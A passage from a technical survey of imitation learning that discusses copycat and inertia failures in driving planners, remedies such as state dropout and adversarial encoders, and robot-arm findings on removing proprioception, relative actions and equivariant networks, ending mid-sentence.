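Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) named the most common form of this failure the copycat problem in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*. Suppose a car decides ten times a second whether to brake or accelerate. In the recording, the driver waits 30 seconds at a red light and then drives for 30 seconds. A policy that repeats the previous action makes one error in 600 decisions, when the light turns green, while a policy that responds to the light but misreads it in 1% of frames makes six. Both training and testing on held-out recordings therefore favour the policy that repeats the previous action.

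A real network usually mixes the shortcut with some attention to the road, so it may stop at the light correctly. Once the car has stopped, its recent motion is zero. In the recordings, a stationary car nearly always stayed still, so the network brakes. The next observation again shows a stationary car, so the network keeps braking and the car stays there after the light has changed. Driving researchers call this the inertia problem. In the kitchen example, the shortcut failed only after somebody moved the bowl, but here the policy's own actions create the unfamiliar situation.

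A policy can copy the car's previous action without receiving it as an explicit input, because two successive camera images show whether the car moved. Wen and colleagues expect copying wherever the expert's actions are strongly correlated over time and the policy can easily recover past actions from its observations. They checked for it in six simulated robots by predicting each action from the nine before it. The cloned policies' actions were easier to predict than the expert's on all six, and on Hopper, a one-legged robot, the prediction error was an eighth of the error for the expert's actions. Under some of the cloned policies, HalfCheetah, a running robot, never started to move.

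*Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (Samsami, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2021) measured inertia in the driving simulator CARLA. It counted a trip as an inertia failure if the car stood almost still for at least 15 seconds before the time limit. Two existing imitation methods failed this way on 40% and 42% of 100 trips in the town that supplied the training data. A car that followed its planned path at constant speed never got stuck but hit another car on 71% of trips, so a low inertia rate alone does not show that a car drives well.

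### Why recorded driving hides the failure

An open-loop test gives the policy one moment from a recorded drive and compares its plan with what the human did next. The human also produced the motion leading up to that moment, so a copycat policy can still use past motion to predict the human's next action. If it misses the green light, it is wrong on one frame. In the next test frame, the human has already pulled away, so the copycat correctly predicts driving from the car's recent motion.

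In a closed-loop test, a simulator moves the car according to the policy's plan, so the car that missed the green light is still stopped at the next step. The policy receives the same misleading motion as input and repeats the error.

The nuPlan benchmark, built from 1,300 hours of real driving in four cities, offers both kinds of test. Its closed-loop simulations last 15 seconds. In the non-reactive version, the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements, while in the reactive version a simple driver model makes them respond to the traffic. All scores run from 0 to 100.

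A planner can outscore another in open-loop tests but drive worse in closed loop. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2023) report an example in *Rethinking Imitation-based Planner for Autonomous Driving*. PDM-Closed, which follows hand-written rules, scored 46 in open loop and 92 in reactive closed loop. PDM-Open, a small network whose only inputs are the centre line of the lane and the car's own history, scored 84 in open loop and 57 in reactive closed loop.

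In *Sequence of Expert*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that open-loop scores improved steadily during training while closed-loop scores fluctuated. The network often achieved its best closed-loop score before training ended. Held-out prediction error is therefore a poor guide to when to stop training, as well as to which inputs to use.

### Finding the causes by experiment

If the engineer doesn't know which inputs are misleading, the policy can be tried with different inputs hidden. De Haan and colleagues represent each choice by a vector G of zeros and ones, with a one for every input the policy may use. They train a single network for all choices:

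π_G(X) = f([X ⊙ G, G])

The product X ⊙ G sets the hidden inputs to zero, and the network also receives G, which shows which inputs are hidden. During training, G changes at random. Afterwards the researchers run the policy with various choices of G, record the total reward for each, and use linear regression to estimate how much each input raises or lowers it. They then favour the choices of G that earn high rewards.

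On the two control tasks, this search took tens of trial runs to find the true causes and come close to the performance of policies without the misleading input. GAIL needed about 1,500 runs on Hopper to do the same. For the Atari games, de Haan and colleagues first compressed each picture into 30 or 50 numbers. The search removed the damage caused by the extra symbol on Pong and UpNDown and reduced it on Enduro.

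The method depends on inputs that keep causes separate from nuisances. When the researchers mixed the inputs of one control task so that each number contained some of both, the reward fell from −137 to −145. The method also requires a reward from the environment or an expert who can answer questions about new situations, so it obtains the missing information by trial instead of from an engineer. This can take dozens of failed trials, which are acceptable for a simulated robot but not for a car on a public road.

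Samsami and colleagues looked for causes of the car's speed in the recordings themselves. They compressed a picture of the surrounding vehicles into 128 numbers, then tested which of these helped predict the car's future speed. Two did, and both mainly described the vehicle in front. A small network used those two to choose the speed. In the training town, this policy got stuck on 6% of trips and collided on 14%, compared with 40% and 25% for the better of the two existing methods.

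Selecting the causes explains little of that improvement. A version that used all 128 numbers got stuck on 4% of trips and collided on 18%, a combined failure rate only two points higher. The improvement more likely came from giving the network that chose the speed only the picture of other vehicles, which hid the car's own speed. Selecting the causes may still help when data are scarce. After both versions were adjusted with 100 examples from a third town, the one with two inputs failed on 29% of trips and the one with 128 failed on 38%.

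### Removing the previous action from the features

Wen and colleagues already knew which nuisance they wanted to remove, so they needed no trial runs. Their policy has an encoder E, which turns the last two observations into features e, and a decoder F, which turns the features into an action. A third network, the adversary D, learns to recover the previous action from the features, while the encoder learns to produce features that prevent this.

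Removing every trace of the previous action would be a mistake. The previous action and the correct next action are usually almost the same, so the encoder would have to discard what the decoder needs. Wen and colleagues therefore give the adversary the correct next action a_t as well. The encoder then gains nothing by hiding information that a_t already contains and removes only the excess. Training minimises

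L(F(e), a_t) − α·L(D(e, a_t), a_{t−1}) + λ·KL

over the encoder and decoder, while the adversary tries to reduce its own error, the second L. The last term is an information bottleneck. It adds noise to the features and penalises the amount of information they carry, without specifying which information to drop. That makes it a generic regulariser, and the experiments tested it separately.

The six robots could observe only their joint positions, so they needed at least two observations to work out how fast they were moving. These are the average rewards over five training runs:

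| Policy | Ant | Hopper | Humanoid | Reacher | Walker2D | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One observation | 1300 | 275 | 587 | −79 | 363 | −38 |
| Two observations | 1750 | 293 | 565 | −64 | 592 | 820 |
| – with dropout on the past one | 830 | 223 | 577 | −80 | 283 | 406 |
| – with bottleneck | 2030 | 473 | 638 | −70 | 962 | 1260 |
| – with adversary | 1970 | 683 | 696 | −57 | 929 | 1260 |
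| – with both | 2150 | 1086 | 671 | −54 | 1296 | 1250 |
| Expert | 2348 | 1780 | 4963 | −10 | 2428 | 1336 |

The generic bottleneck did surprisingly well, beating the plain policy on five of the six robots and roughly equalling the adversary on Ant, Walker2D and HalfCheetah. Only the Hopper and Reacher results clearly support Wen and colleagues' claim that the adversary is the most important component. On Hopper and Walker2D, combining the bottleneck and the adversary worked much better than using either alone.

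They also tried the cruder adversary, which does not receive the next action and so pushes the encoder to remove everything about the previous one, including information that helps predict the next. Adding this adversary to the bottleneck lowered the reward from 1260 to 795 on HalfCheetah and from 473 to 322 on Hopper, but raised it on Walker2D.

Held-out error was misleading here as well. On Hopper, the plain policy had less than a tenth of the adversarial policy's error in predicting the expert's next action, yet it earned less than half the reward. Wen and colleagues had not yet achieved a significant improvement with camera images, a limitation that matters particularly for cars.

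### Planning from the current position

Cheng and colleagues tested the constraint on recorded city traffic. Their planner receives the map, the route, the traffic lights and two seconds of the other vehicles' movements, and it plans the car's path for the next eight seconds. They varied what it knew about the car itself. These are the scores on randomly chosen nuPlan scenarios:

| What the planner knows about its own car | Open loop | Closed loop, non-reactive | Closed loop, reactive |
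|---|---|---|---|
| Past motion | 90.28 | 61.02 | 59.85 |
| Position and heading only | 81.13 | 85.99 | 79.38 |
| – plus speed | 86.42 | 81.32 | 75.75 |
| – plus speed and acceleration | 87.71 | 81.76 | 74.51 |
| – plus speed, acceleration and steering | 88.45 | 83.32 | 77.52 |

Removing the car's past motion from the input raised the non-reactive score by 20 to 25 points. The planner with the worst open-loop score drove best, even though it was not given the car's speed. Adding the current speed, acceleration and steering angle improved the open-loop score but made the driving worse, so the current state alone can also provide a shortcut. When Cheng and colleagues changed only the steering angle in the input during one left turn, from 0.15 to 0.5 radians, the planned path left the road.

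But a planner that isn't given its car's speed can't determine whether the car is moving, so Cheng and colleagues built a state dropout encoder. It turns each variable in the car's state into its own vector and combines the vectors through attention, a mechanism that learns how much weight to give each one. During training, it randomly removes the vectors for speed, acceleration and steering, but never those for position and heading. The planner has to learn to drive without the removed variables but can still use them when they are present. The full system, PlanTF, removes each of them 75% of the time.

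In a paired comparison, state dropout raised the non-reactive score from 83.19 to 86.48 and the reactive score from 74.79 to 80.59. The reactive gain may be smaller than it looks, because what appears to be the same planner scored 77.52 without dropout in the experiment above.

Cheng and colleagues also claim better closed-loop driving than with position and heading alone, but the evidence is mixed. PlanTF leads by only half a point on the non-reactive test, and when Li and colleagues later trained PlanTF four times, changing only the random seed, the scores varied by almost two points. On a harder set of scenarios, PlanTF was better in the non-reactive test (72.68 against 68.44) but worse in the reactive one (61.70 against 63.14). Its advantage is clear only in open loop, where it scored 87.07.

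Much of the benefit of hiding past motion depended on augmentation. The researchers shifted the car slightly in the training scenes and kept the human's path as the target, which teaches the planner to return to that path. They also recalculated all coordinates relative to the shifted car. For the planner given only position and heading, this raised the non-reactive score from 71.86 to 85.99. For the planner with past motion, a similar treatment that also corrected the target path barely changed the score (65.84 before, 65.14 after). Without augmentation, hiding past motion raised the score by only about six points. As with TRAIL, the constraint and the augmentation worked far better together than separately.

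### Ordinary dropout and targeted dropout

Ordinary dropout removes inputs at random, so it is as likely to remove a pedestrian ahead as the car's own speed. De Haan and colleagues tried it on policies that received the previous action as an extra input. Dropout helped on both control tasks, though much less than their search for causes did, and on only one of the three Atari games.

They presented this baseline as the method of ChauffeurNet, a 2018 driving system from Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale. But ChauffeurNet removed only the car's past positions, and did so in half of the training examples (Zhou, Shi and Li, 2025, *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner*). The weak result for ordinary dropout is therefore little evidence of how well ChauffeurNet's method works.

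Targeted dropout can also fail. When Wen and colleagues applied dropout only to past observations, the policy did worse than with no dropout on five of their six robots. The policy could infer the previous action from those observations, but they were also its only source of information about the robot's speed. PlanTF could tolerate losing its own speed more often because it could still use the map and surrounding traffic to work out where to go. Raising its dropout rate from 25% to 50% and then 75% increased its non-reactive score from 81.70 to 83.71 and then 86.48.

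Cheng and colleagues did not test ordinary dropout at the same rates, so their results don't show how much of the gain came from choosing the right variables. The comparison between the bottleneck and the adversary is still the closest these experiments come to testing generic constraints directly against targeted ones, and the two methods performed nearly equally on half of the robots.

A penalty in the loss can have a similar effect. In 2023, Seo, Hwang and colleagues proposed past action leakage regularisation (PALR), which adds a term to the behaviour cloning loss to stop the policy from overfitting to information about past actions that leaks into its observations. Although it is called regularisation, PALR is a domain-specific constraint as this report uses the term, because its penalty targets one known nuisance.

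### When history helps

A car's history can also contain useful information that the present scene lacks. For example, a driver who has begun to overtake intends to finish, but a planner that starts afresh at every step may abandon the manoeuvre halfway. In *LHPF*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2024) addressed this by feeding a planner's earlier plans back into it. They froze Pluto, a successor to PlanTF, and trained a new decoder that combines the current scene with a sum of the internal representations of recent plans. They kept state dropout for the car's own speed, acceleration and steering.

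On 1,090 nuPlan scenarios, the reactive score rose from 78.76 to 81.25 and progress along the route from 75.08 to 78.59. The non-reactive score fell from 89.04 to 88.81, and the collision scores, where higher is better, dropped by one to two points in both tests. The authors think the planner drives more assertively to carry out its original intention.

Part of the reactive gain came from a new penalty on uncomfortable driving. Without this penalty, the version with past plans scored 80.53, still above Pluto. Combining the plans through attention instead of a sum gave 77.76, below Pluto. Plans taken one second apart worked best, but using a plan from every tenth of a second pushed the reactive score below the baseline. Wang, Tian and colleagues attribute this drop to noise. Copying is another possible cause, since a plan made a tenth of a second ago is almost the same as the correct plan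 now.

The LHPF paper also describes its planner as the first purely learned one to outperform the expert, scoring 81.25 against 81.24. The margin is negligible, and the expert is a replay of the recorded drive, which can't respond when the simulated traffic departs from the recording. The same replay scored 93.68 when the traffic followed the recording. A more modest but more useful finding is that a planner prevented from using its own past motion as a shortcut can still benefit from remembering its earlier plans.

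### Closed-loop results and a causal benchmark from 2025

Li and colleagues compared several planners on nuPlan in 2025 and added a generic improvement. They trained the same network several times with different random seeds, then alternated between two of the copies at each planning step. This can help even if both copies rely on shortcuts, because one may interrupt an error that the other would have continued.

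| Planner | Non-reactive | Reactive |
|---|---|---|
| PlanTF | 84.69 | 76.15 |
| – two copies taking turns | 86.90 | 79.70 |
| Pluto without rules | 88.78 | 78.01 |
| – two copies taking turns | 90.94 | 81.81 |
| Diffusion Planner without rules | 89.85 | 82.88 |
| PDM-Closed (rules only) | 92.84 | 92.13 |
| Diffusion Planner with rules | 94.26 | 92.90 |

Taking turns uses no knowledge of driving, yet it raised PlanTF's score by two to four points. This gain is similar to the gain from state dropout and adds to it, since PlanTF already includes state dropout. Li and colleagues chose the best pairs on the same scenarios they report, which inflates the results. When they chose a pair for Pluto on separate scenarios, it still scored 91.2 in the non-reactive test, while the single copies scored between 88.7 and 90.3. In reactive traffic, planners with hand-written rules still scored about ten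 points higher than purely learned ones.

Zhou, Shi and Li object that researchers usually test remedies for copying on the original recordings, where the future depends heavily on the past. If most cars go straight on at a junction, a planner that extends its past motion will often be right even in closed loop. Their causal benchmark keeps the first second of a real drive from the Waymo Open Dataset and changes the destination. An algorithm searches the map for other destinations, about as far away as the original, that the car could reach by going straight, turning or changing lanes. The past motion is identical in every version, so the planner can't use it to work out which way to go.

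They used the benchmark to compare an imitation planner with one that also learned by trial and error in simulation, and they report that the second planner was safer and adapted better to the new goals. The added training rewarded progress and penalised collisions, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of hiding past motion. Researchers could isolate that effect by running the same planner on the benchmark with and without its history.

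## Robot arms: removing the robot's own position and predicting relative motion

A policy can predict a demonstrator's next action from the robot arm's position, much as it can predict a driver's from the car's recent motion. Most arm policies receive camera images together with proprioception, the robot's readings of its own joint angles or hand position. If every demonstration took place at the same table, the policy can learn to close the gripper at a certain height and largely ignore the images. In *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2025) removed proprioception from the input. They mainly used π0, one of the models that failed in LIBERO-PRO when objects moved. Several of the researchers work for Spirit AI, and the two lead authors did the research as interns there, so results from other groups are particularly useful.

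### The same picture at two table heights

Suppose a camera on the robot's wrist looks down at a pen. If the table and the hand both rise by 10 cm, the camera's picture stays the same, and so does the movement the hand should make. Zhao and colleagues therefore have the policy predict a displacement of the end-effector, which is the hand or tool at the end of the arm. If p_t is the hand's position and orientation, the next one is

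p_{t+1} = p_t ⊕ Δp_t

where ⊕ means that the robot adds the movement and applies the rotation. The right Δp_t depends only on what the camera shows, so a policy that has learned it at one height can use it at another.

An absolute action, such as "go to 85 cm", is right for only one table. Relative joint actions, which are changes in the joint angles, have a less obvious problem. The movement they produce also depends on the angles θ_t from which the arm starts:

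Δp_t = f(Δθ_t, θ_t)

In a simplified example, a robot arm has a shoulder, an elbow and two 50 cm links, and it works at two tables of different heights. At the lower table, the hand starts 60 cm in front of the shoulder and level with it. To move the hand 20 cm straight down, the shoulder must turn 20.8 degrees and the elbow must open 4.7 degrees. At the other table, where the surface and the hand's starting position are both 10 cm higher, the same movement takes 18.9 degrees at the shoulder, and the elbow ends at its starting angle. If the policy repeats the joint changes from the lower table there, the hand ends up 3.3 cm too far from the robot, which is enough to miss a pen.

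A policy that received its joint angles could choose the right joint change at each height. Without proprioception it can't, because the wrist camera image is the same at both heights. Zhao and colleagues tried four kinds of action without proprioception, and all of them worked perfectly in the training set-up. After the table moved, relative end-effector actions still succeeded 98% of the time, while absolute end-effector actions and both kinds of joint action never succeeded. The failure of relative joint actions in this test is weak evidence of how they perform in a policy that does receive its joint angles.

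### Raising and lowering the table

In the main test, the robot had to pick up a pen and put it into a holder. Zhao and colleagues recorded 300 demonstrations, about five hours of data, always with the table at 80 cm and the holder in the same place. They then ran 30 trials at each of three table heights. Every policy used relative end-effector actions.

| Position input | Wrist cameras | 80 cm (training) | 72 cm | 90 cm |
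|---|---|---|---|---|
| Given | One normal | 30/30 | 0/30 | 0/30 |
| Given, with random noise on height | One normal | 30/30 | 24/30 | 11/30 |
| Given, corrected for table height | One normal | 30/30 | 30/30 | 30/30 |
| Removed | One normal | 30/30 | 30/30 | 17/30 |
| Removed | Two wide-angle | 30/30 | 30/30 | 29/30 |

The scores at 80 cm are identical, so testing only in the familiar set-up would not have revealed the first policy's problem. That policy also shows that relative actions are not enough, because its output could have stayed the same at every table but changed in response to the unfamiliar height reading.

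Adding noise to an input is milder than removing it. Zhao and colleagues shifted the height reading by a random amount of up to 5 cm during training, which makes it less useful for prediction, but the policy can still learn to rely on it. The test tables were 8 cm lower and 10 cm higher, so both shifts were larger than the noise. With the same camera, the policy succeeded in 47 of 60 trials at the new heights when the input was removed and in 35 when noise was added. That gap is about 2.4 standard errors, though the difference at 90 cm alone could be due to chance. Wider noise might have done better, but they report results only for this range.

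Zhao and colleagues also applied the noise only to height, the coordinate they planned to change, so it was not a fully generic regulariser. The comparison is between two ways of using the same knowledge about the task.

With a single normal camera, correcting the height reading worked better than removing it. The researchers manually shifted the reading to cancel the change in table height, and the policy succeeded in all 60 trials at the new heights. The policy evidently benefits from knowing the hand's height above the table, even though the height above the floor is misleading. Removing the reading discards both, which probably explains some of the 13 failures at 90 cm. Images from the wide-angle cameras could supply the missing information.

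Correcting the reading is not a practical remedy, because someone has to measure the table's height. But the test casts doubt on Zhao and colleagues' conclusion that state inputs "inherently limit spatial generalization", because the problem here came from measuring height from a fixed origin.

They also tried other fixes for policies that keep the input, this time with two wide-angle cameras. These are the average success rates at the two new heights:

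| Treatment | Success |
|---|---|
| Position input removed | 98.3% |
| Random noise on height | 63.3% |
| Demonstrations at table heights from 75 to 84 cm | 11.7% |
| Training on two tasks together | 0% |
| LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights | 0% |

Surprisingly, the network usually failed at 72 and 90 cm, just outside the recorded range, even with 30 demonstrations at each centimetre of height within it. In the kitchen example, one more demonstration was enough to determine the weights of a linear policy. But a large network can fit all the recorded heights without learning a rule that extends beyond them.

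### Pens, shirts and a refrigerator

Zhao and colleagues report that removing proprioception raised the average success rate on their real-world tasks from 0% to 85% when the height changed and from 6% to 64% when the horizontal position changed. The height tests covered three pick-and-place tasks. In the horizontal tests on those tasks, they moved the target object, such as the pen holder, by 5 or 10 cm.

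Zhao and colleagues could test two harder tasks only horizontally. In the first, a pair of arms folded a shirt after the researchers had moved one arm, or both in opposite directions, by 15 cm. Removing proprioception raised success from 18.3% to 83.4%. In the second, a robot with a movable torso and legs had to open a refrigerator, take out a bottle and close the door. When the refrigerator had moved, removing proprioception raised success from 11.7% to 78.4%. They used 10,000 demonstrations for these tasks, so a large number of similar recordings did not prevent the policy from depending on the robot's position.

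Removing proprioception also helped models other than π0. In the pen task, it raised the height score from 0% to 93.3% for ACT, a smaller network that predicts several actions at once, and from 0% to 86.7% for a diffusion policy. On the standard LIBERO tests, however, π0 scored 93.8% with proprioception and 94.5% without it.

Removing proprioception also helped when the researchers moved the shirt-folding policy to a different robot. They fine-tuned it on 100 new demonstrations, and after 5,000 training steps it succeeded 70.0% of the time without proprioception and 33.3% with it. After 10,000 steps, the success rates were 96.7% and 76.7%. The two robots measured hand position from different origins, so the policy with proprioception had to learn a new meaning for the same numbers.

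In the pen task, horizontal changes remained harder than changes in height, with a 58% success rate compared to 98%. Raising the table moves the pen and the holder together, but moving only the holder changes the distance between them, so the argument about identical pictures doesn't apply. The egocentric view in MAGICAL had the same limitation.

### What the cameras have to show

A policy without proprioception has to get everything from its images. Zhao and colleagues call this condition full task observation, and they tested it by giving the policy different cameras in the pen task:

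| Cameras | New height | New horizontal position |
|---|---|---|
| Overhead only | 21.7% | 13.3% |
| Overhead and one normal wrist camera | 86.7% | 26.7% |
| Overhead and two normal wrist cameras | 92.0% | 40.0% |
| Overhead and one wide-angle wrist camera | 91.7% | 50.0% |
| Overhead and two wide-angle wrist cameras | 98.3% | 58.3% |
| Two wide-angle wrist cameras only | 100% | 100% |

The score of 86.7% doesn't match the 47 successes in 60 trials (78.3%) in the earlier table, although the set-up appears to be the same. Differences of a few points in these tests therefore mean little, but the overall trend is clear.

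The last row concerns the overhead camera. This camera stays still while the arm moves, so its images still contain the absolute position that the researchers had removed from the other inputs. Its view also becomes unfamiliar when the table or the holder moves. With the table at 100 cm, the policy succeeded every time without the overhead camera and never with it. With the holder 20 cm from its usual place, the policy scored 80% without the camera and 0% with it.

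Wrist cameras may also explain why the horizontal shift stopped mattering. While the robot places the pen, the cameras mostly show the holder and its surroundings, which look the same wherever the pen came from. Both the pickup and the placement can then look familiar to the policy, even if the pen and holder are further apart than in training.

This solution depends on the object being in view. If the holder leaves a normal wrist camera's view, the policy has little basis for choosing a direction, while a policy with proprioception can at least move the arm to the usual place. Removing the overhead camera makes this worse for any object that starts outside the wrist cameras' view. Zhao and colleagues also mention that a new background may require more fine-tuning, and that when a two-arm robot uses only one arm, changes in the idle arm's view occasionally make it move unexpectedly.

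### Results from other groups

The nearest thing to a replication comes from the robot company Telexistence. Alvarez, Watanabe and colleagues (2026), in *When Absolute State Fails*, trained a robot to pick up bottles at the back of convenience store shelves and set them upright. The arm rides on two rails, so its rail positions differ from shelf to shelf. They trained ACT policies on 2,500 demonstrations and compared three treatments of the rails:

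| Rail position given to the policy | Rail movement predicted | Familiar places | New places and bottles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | Absolute target | 5% | 0% |
| None | Relative to the current position | 20% | 20% |
| Relative to the start of the attempt | Relative to the start of the attempt | 50% | 25% |

As in the pen task, the policy without a position input did not get worse in new places, but its success rate was low everywhere. The best policy knew how far it had moved since the start, without knowing which shelf it was at. If s_t is the rail position and a_t the target, it used

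s′_t = s_t − s_0 and a′_t = a_t − s_0

This automates the correction for table height that Zhao and colleagues made by hand. It presumably works only if the robot starts each attempt at a similar place relative to the bottle.

The evidence for removing position is limited here. The difference between 20% and 25% is too small to interpret, since the policy with no rail position had only 36 trials. Alvarez and colleagues also kept absolute readings for the rest of the arm, and they changed the input and the action together. They stopped testing the absolute policy in new places because its movements were dangerous, and gave it a score of zero there.

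Some tasks benefit from proprioception. In *How Should Vision-Language-Action Models Use Proprioceptive State?*, a different group, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), fine-tuned π0.5 on 45 tasks in simulated kitchens and ran 50 trials of each. The policy succeeded 54.6% of the time without proprioception and between 55.7% and 57.7% with it, depending on how the readings entered the network. Only the best version, with the readings in the text prompt, was clearly better than the policy without proprioception. The 95% interval for its gain was 0.2 to 6.1 percentage points.

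The gains varied more between tasks than the averages show. The text version gained 7.0 points on pick-and-place tasks but only 1.6 on articulated objects, which have moving parts such as hinges. Placing the readings alongside the image and language features gained 6.1 points on articulated objects but lost 1.2 on knobs and switches. Zhao, Chen and colleagues did not deliberately move the robot or table away from the training positions, so the shortcut was unlikely to hurt performance. Their readings also included the mobile base's position in the room, which may explain some of the benefit.

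Other researchers keep part of the input. *PALM* (2026) drops the hand's two horizontal coordinates but keeps its height, its orientation and whether the gripper is open. That suits a robot whose table never changes height, but height was the reading that caused trouble in the pen task. *mimic-one* (Nava, Montesinos and colleagues, 2025) uses a robotic hand with 16 independently controlled movements. It measures the arm's position relative to its latest observed position but keeps absolute finger angles, because relative angles would lose information about the grasp.

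*GeoProp* (2026) points out that relative actions reduce a policy's access to the arm's absolute position. It keeps the position readings and links them to the hand's location in the image, to stop the policy from using position separately from vision. Several groups have reported this problem. According to *Policy-Induced Hand Priors in Humanoid Dual-Arm Manipulation* (2026), a study called GAP found that policies can favour the compact position signal during training and so learn less from the images.

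### Absolute, step-wise and chunk-wise actions

"Relative" can mean two things when a policy predicts a whole sequence of actions at once, which researchers call a chunk. Suppose the hand is at 30 cm and the demonstrator moves it to 32, 35 and 39 cm over the next three steps. A policy can express the same movement in three ways:

| Type of action | Output | Resulting positions from 30 cm | The same output from 40 cm |
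|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 32, 35, 39 | 32, 35, 39 | 32, 35, 39 |
| Step-wise delta | +2, +3, +4 | 32, 35, 39 | 42, 45, 49 |
| Chunk-wise delta | +2, +5, +9 | 32, 35, 39 | 42, 45, 49 |

A step-wise delta is the change from the previous position in the sequence, while a chunk-wise delta is the change from the position at the start of the chunk. Both are relative to the hand's position, but they respond differently to errors. For example, a hand at 30 cm should move to 32, 35 and 39 cm, but the policy predicts +3 instead of +2 for the first step. With step-wise deltas, the hand goes to 33, 36 and 40 cm, so every position is wrong. With chunk-wise deltas, it goes to 33, 35 and 39 cm, so only the first is wrong.

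In *Demystifying Action Space Design for Robotic Manipulation Policies*, Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) calculate that a step-wise policy predicting a chunk of k steps can multiply the overall size of its prediction errors by about (2k + 1)/π, or nearly 39 for the 60-step chunks they used in training. For chunk-wise and absolute actions, the factor is 1. The worst case requires errors that mostly push in the same direction, so typical errors grow less. On a real arm, chunk-wise actions still beat step-wise ones by at least 10% on average over three tasks.

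The names vary between papers. Nava and colleagues call the step-wise version "delta" and the chunk-wise version "relative". They warn that a chunk must start from the hand's last observed position rather than the first position the human operator commanded, because the policy doesn't have that command when it runs. In their bread-picking task, using the wrong starting point or absolute actions cut the success rate from 93.3% to at most 56.7%.

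### The 2026 study of action spaces

Feng and colleagues ran more than 13,000 trials on real robots and trained over 500 models. They compared absolute with chunk-wise delta actions, and joint angles with end-effector positions. Their main real-world tasks were touching a cube, picking up a cup, putting a cup on a plate and using two arms to put a cube into a bowl. They also used ten simulated tasks.

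They trained one kind of network by ordinary regression and another by flow matching, which, like diffusion, turns random noise into an action. These are the average scores, which give partial credit for progress on the real tasks:

| Network | End-effector, absolute | End-effector, delta | Joints, absolute | Joints, delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 63.4 | 78.4 | 71.2 | 79.7 |
| Flow matching | 71.9 | 82.9 | 79.6 | 88.0 |

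Delta actions outperformed absolute actions by 8 to 15 points. The comparison was fair to absolute actions because Feng and colleagues first searched for the best number of steps to execute before the policy took a new observation. Delta actions worked better with 30 steps and absolute actions with 60. The researchers suggest that a network can learn a nearby displacement more easily than a position in the whole workspace.

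The advantage also held on average across different numbers of demonstrations and lengths of training, but not on every task. In the two-arm task, absolute end-effector actions beat the delta version in about two thirds of these settings, for both kinds of network. With flow matching and 500 demonstrations, for example, absolute actions scored 78.3 and delta actions scored 71.7.

Whether joint or end-effector control worked better depended more on the training method and the amount of data. With delta actions and regression, end-effector control scored higher with 100 demonstrations per task (75.6 against 69.7), but joint control scored slightly higher with 500 (91.3 against 90.0). With flow matching, joint control led at every data size, by three to seven points. Feng and colleagues argue that joint angles have a more complicated relationship to the image, so learning them takes more data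 or a more powerful network. But joint control avoids inverse kinematics, the calculation that converts a hand position into joint angles and can become unstable in some arm positions.

End-effector actions narrowed the gap with joint actions, and sometimes outperformed them, when Feng and colleagues fine-tuned π0 or trained one policy for two different kinds of arm. A hand movement, unlike a set of joint changes, makes sense on both arms. The researchers describe this part of the work as preliminary.

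Their preference for joint control on a fixed robot doesn't contradict the pen test. In the real-robot experiments, they placed objects on the same six-by-six grid for training and testing to avoid a distribution shift. The scores therefore show which actions a network learns best in familiar conditions, but not how it would perform if the table were raised.

Joint control may also suit a single arm better than a whole body. Astribot Team (2025), in *Towards Human-level Intelligence via Human-like Whole-Body Manipulation*, compared joint and end-effector control on the company's own robot. On a tabletop task, the joint policy succeeded in 18 of 20 trials and the end-effector policy in 19. When the robot had to use its base, torso and arms to sort objects on the ground, the joint policy scored 5 and the end-effector policy 18. The company attributes this to the fact that a small error in a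 joint near the base moves everything beyond it.

A displacement also needs a set of axes. If it uses the axes of the robot's base, the numbers stay the same when the robot and the scene shift together, but change when the objects and the hand turn relative to the base. If it uses the hand's own axes, the numbers stay the same in both cases. Some policies use the axes of the camera image instead. Astribot compared base and hand axes on three tasks. The hand's axes gave more successes on two of them, but the differences were only two or three successes in 20.

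### When the same command produces a different movement

Relative end-effector actions carry over to another position or robot only if the arm makes the movement the policy commands. Many robots move less than commanded. Lee, Jeon and colleagues (2026) found in *SPACE* that the shortfall differs even between two robots of the same model. Their policy, trained on commands recorded from one Franka arm, succeeded in 98% of trials on that arm but only 18% on another.

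Their remedy is to train the policy on the displacement Δp that the hand achieved in the demonstrations, instead of the command u that the operator sent. A small linear model then converts each predicted displacement into a command for the robot in use:

u = W·Δp + b

Lee and colleagues fit W and b from ten short sequences of random movement, which takes less than a minute, and keep adjusting them while the robot works. With this method, the policy succeeded in 84% of trials on the second arm. In a separate test, they trained a policy only on demonstrations from a UR5, a different model of arm, and had a Franka sweep a cloth across a table. Their method succeeded 92% of the time, while a policy trained on the UR5's commands always failed because the Franka's hand stopped short.

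## Networks built to respect rotation and scale

A policy that predicts movements relative to the hand can cope with a higher table, but it may still fail when a drawer faces a new direction, because the movement has to turn with the drawer. An ordinary network has to learn this from demonstrations of drawers at many angles, whereas an equivariant network is built so that its predicted movement turns with the drawer. Several groups have built such networks for robot arms and report large gains, but many of their baselines lacked the same sensors or data augmentation. The gains are mostly smaller in comparisons that matched these.

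### Quarter turns of a tabletop

Turns of a tabletop by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees form a simple symmetry group. A group is a set of transformations in which combining any two gives another member of the set, and each can be undone by a member of the set. Two turns of 90 degrees make a turn of 180, and a turn of 270 degrees undoes a turn of 90.

Suppose the robot's hand is at the centre of the table, and positions are measured in centimetres east and north of the centre. In the only demonstration, an object lies at (10, 0) and the demonstrator moves the hand there. The policy f(x, y) = (x, 0) fits this demonstration perfectly but doesn't use the second coordinate, so if the object lies at (0, 10), the hand doesn't move.

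Averaging over the group makes any policy equivariant. Elesedy and Zaidi (2021), in *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models*, define the averaged policy as

f̄(x) = average over all g in G of g⁻¹·f(g·x)

That is, turn the scene, run the policy, turn its output back, and average the results for all the turns. For the object at (0, 10), with anticlockwise turns, the steps are:

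| Turn | Object after the turn | Policy's output | Output turned back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | (0, 10) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 90° | (−10, 0) | (−10, 0) | (0, 10) |
| 180° | (0, −10) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 270° | (10, 0) | (10, 0) | (0, 10) |

The average is (0, 5). For the object at (10, 0), the average is (5, 0), so the movement now turns with the scene. But the hand stops halfway to the object in every direction, including the one in the demonstration, so an equivariant policy can still be wrong.

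It works better to train the policy with the symmetry already in place. A general linear policy has four weights:

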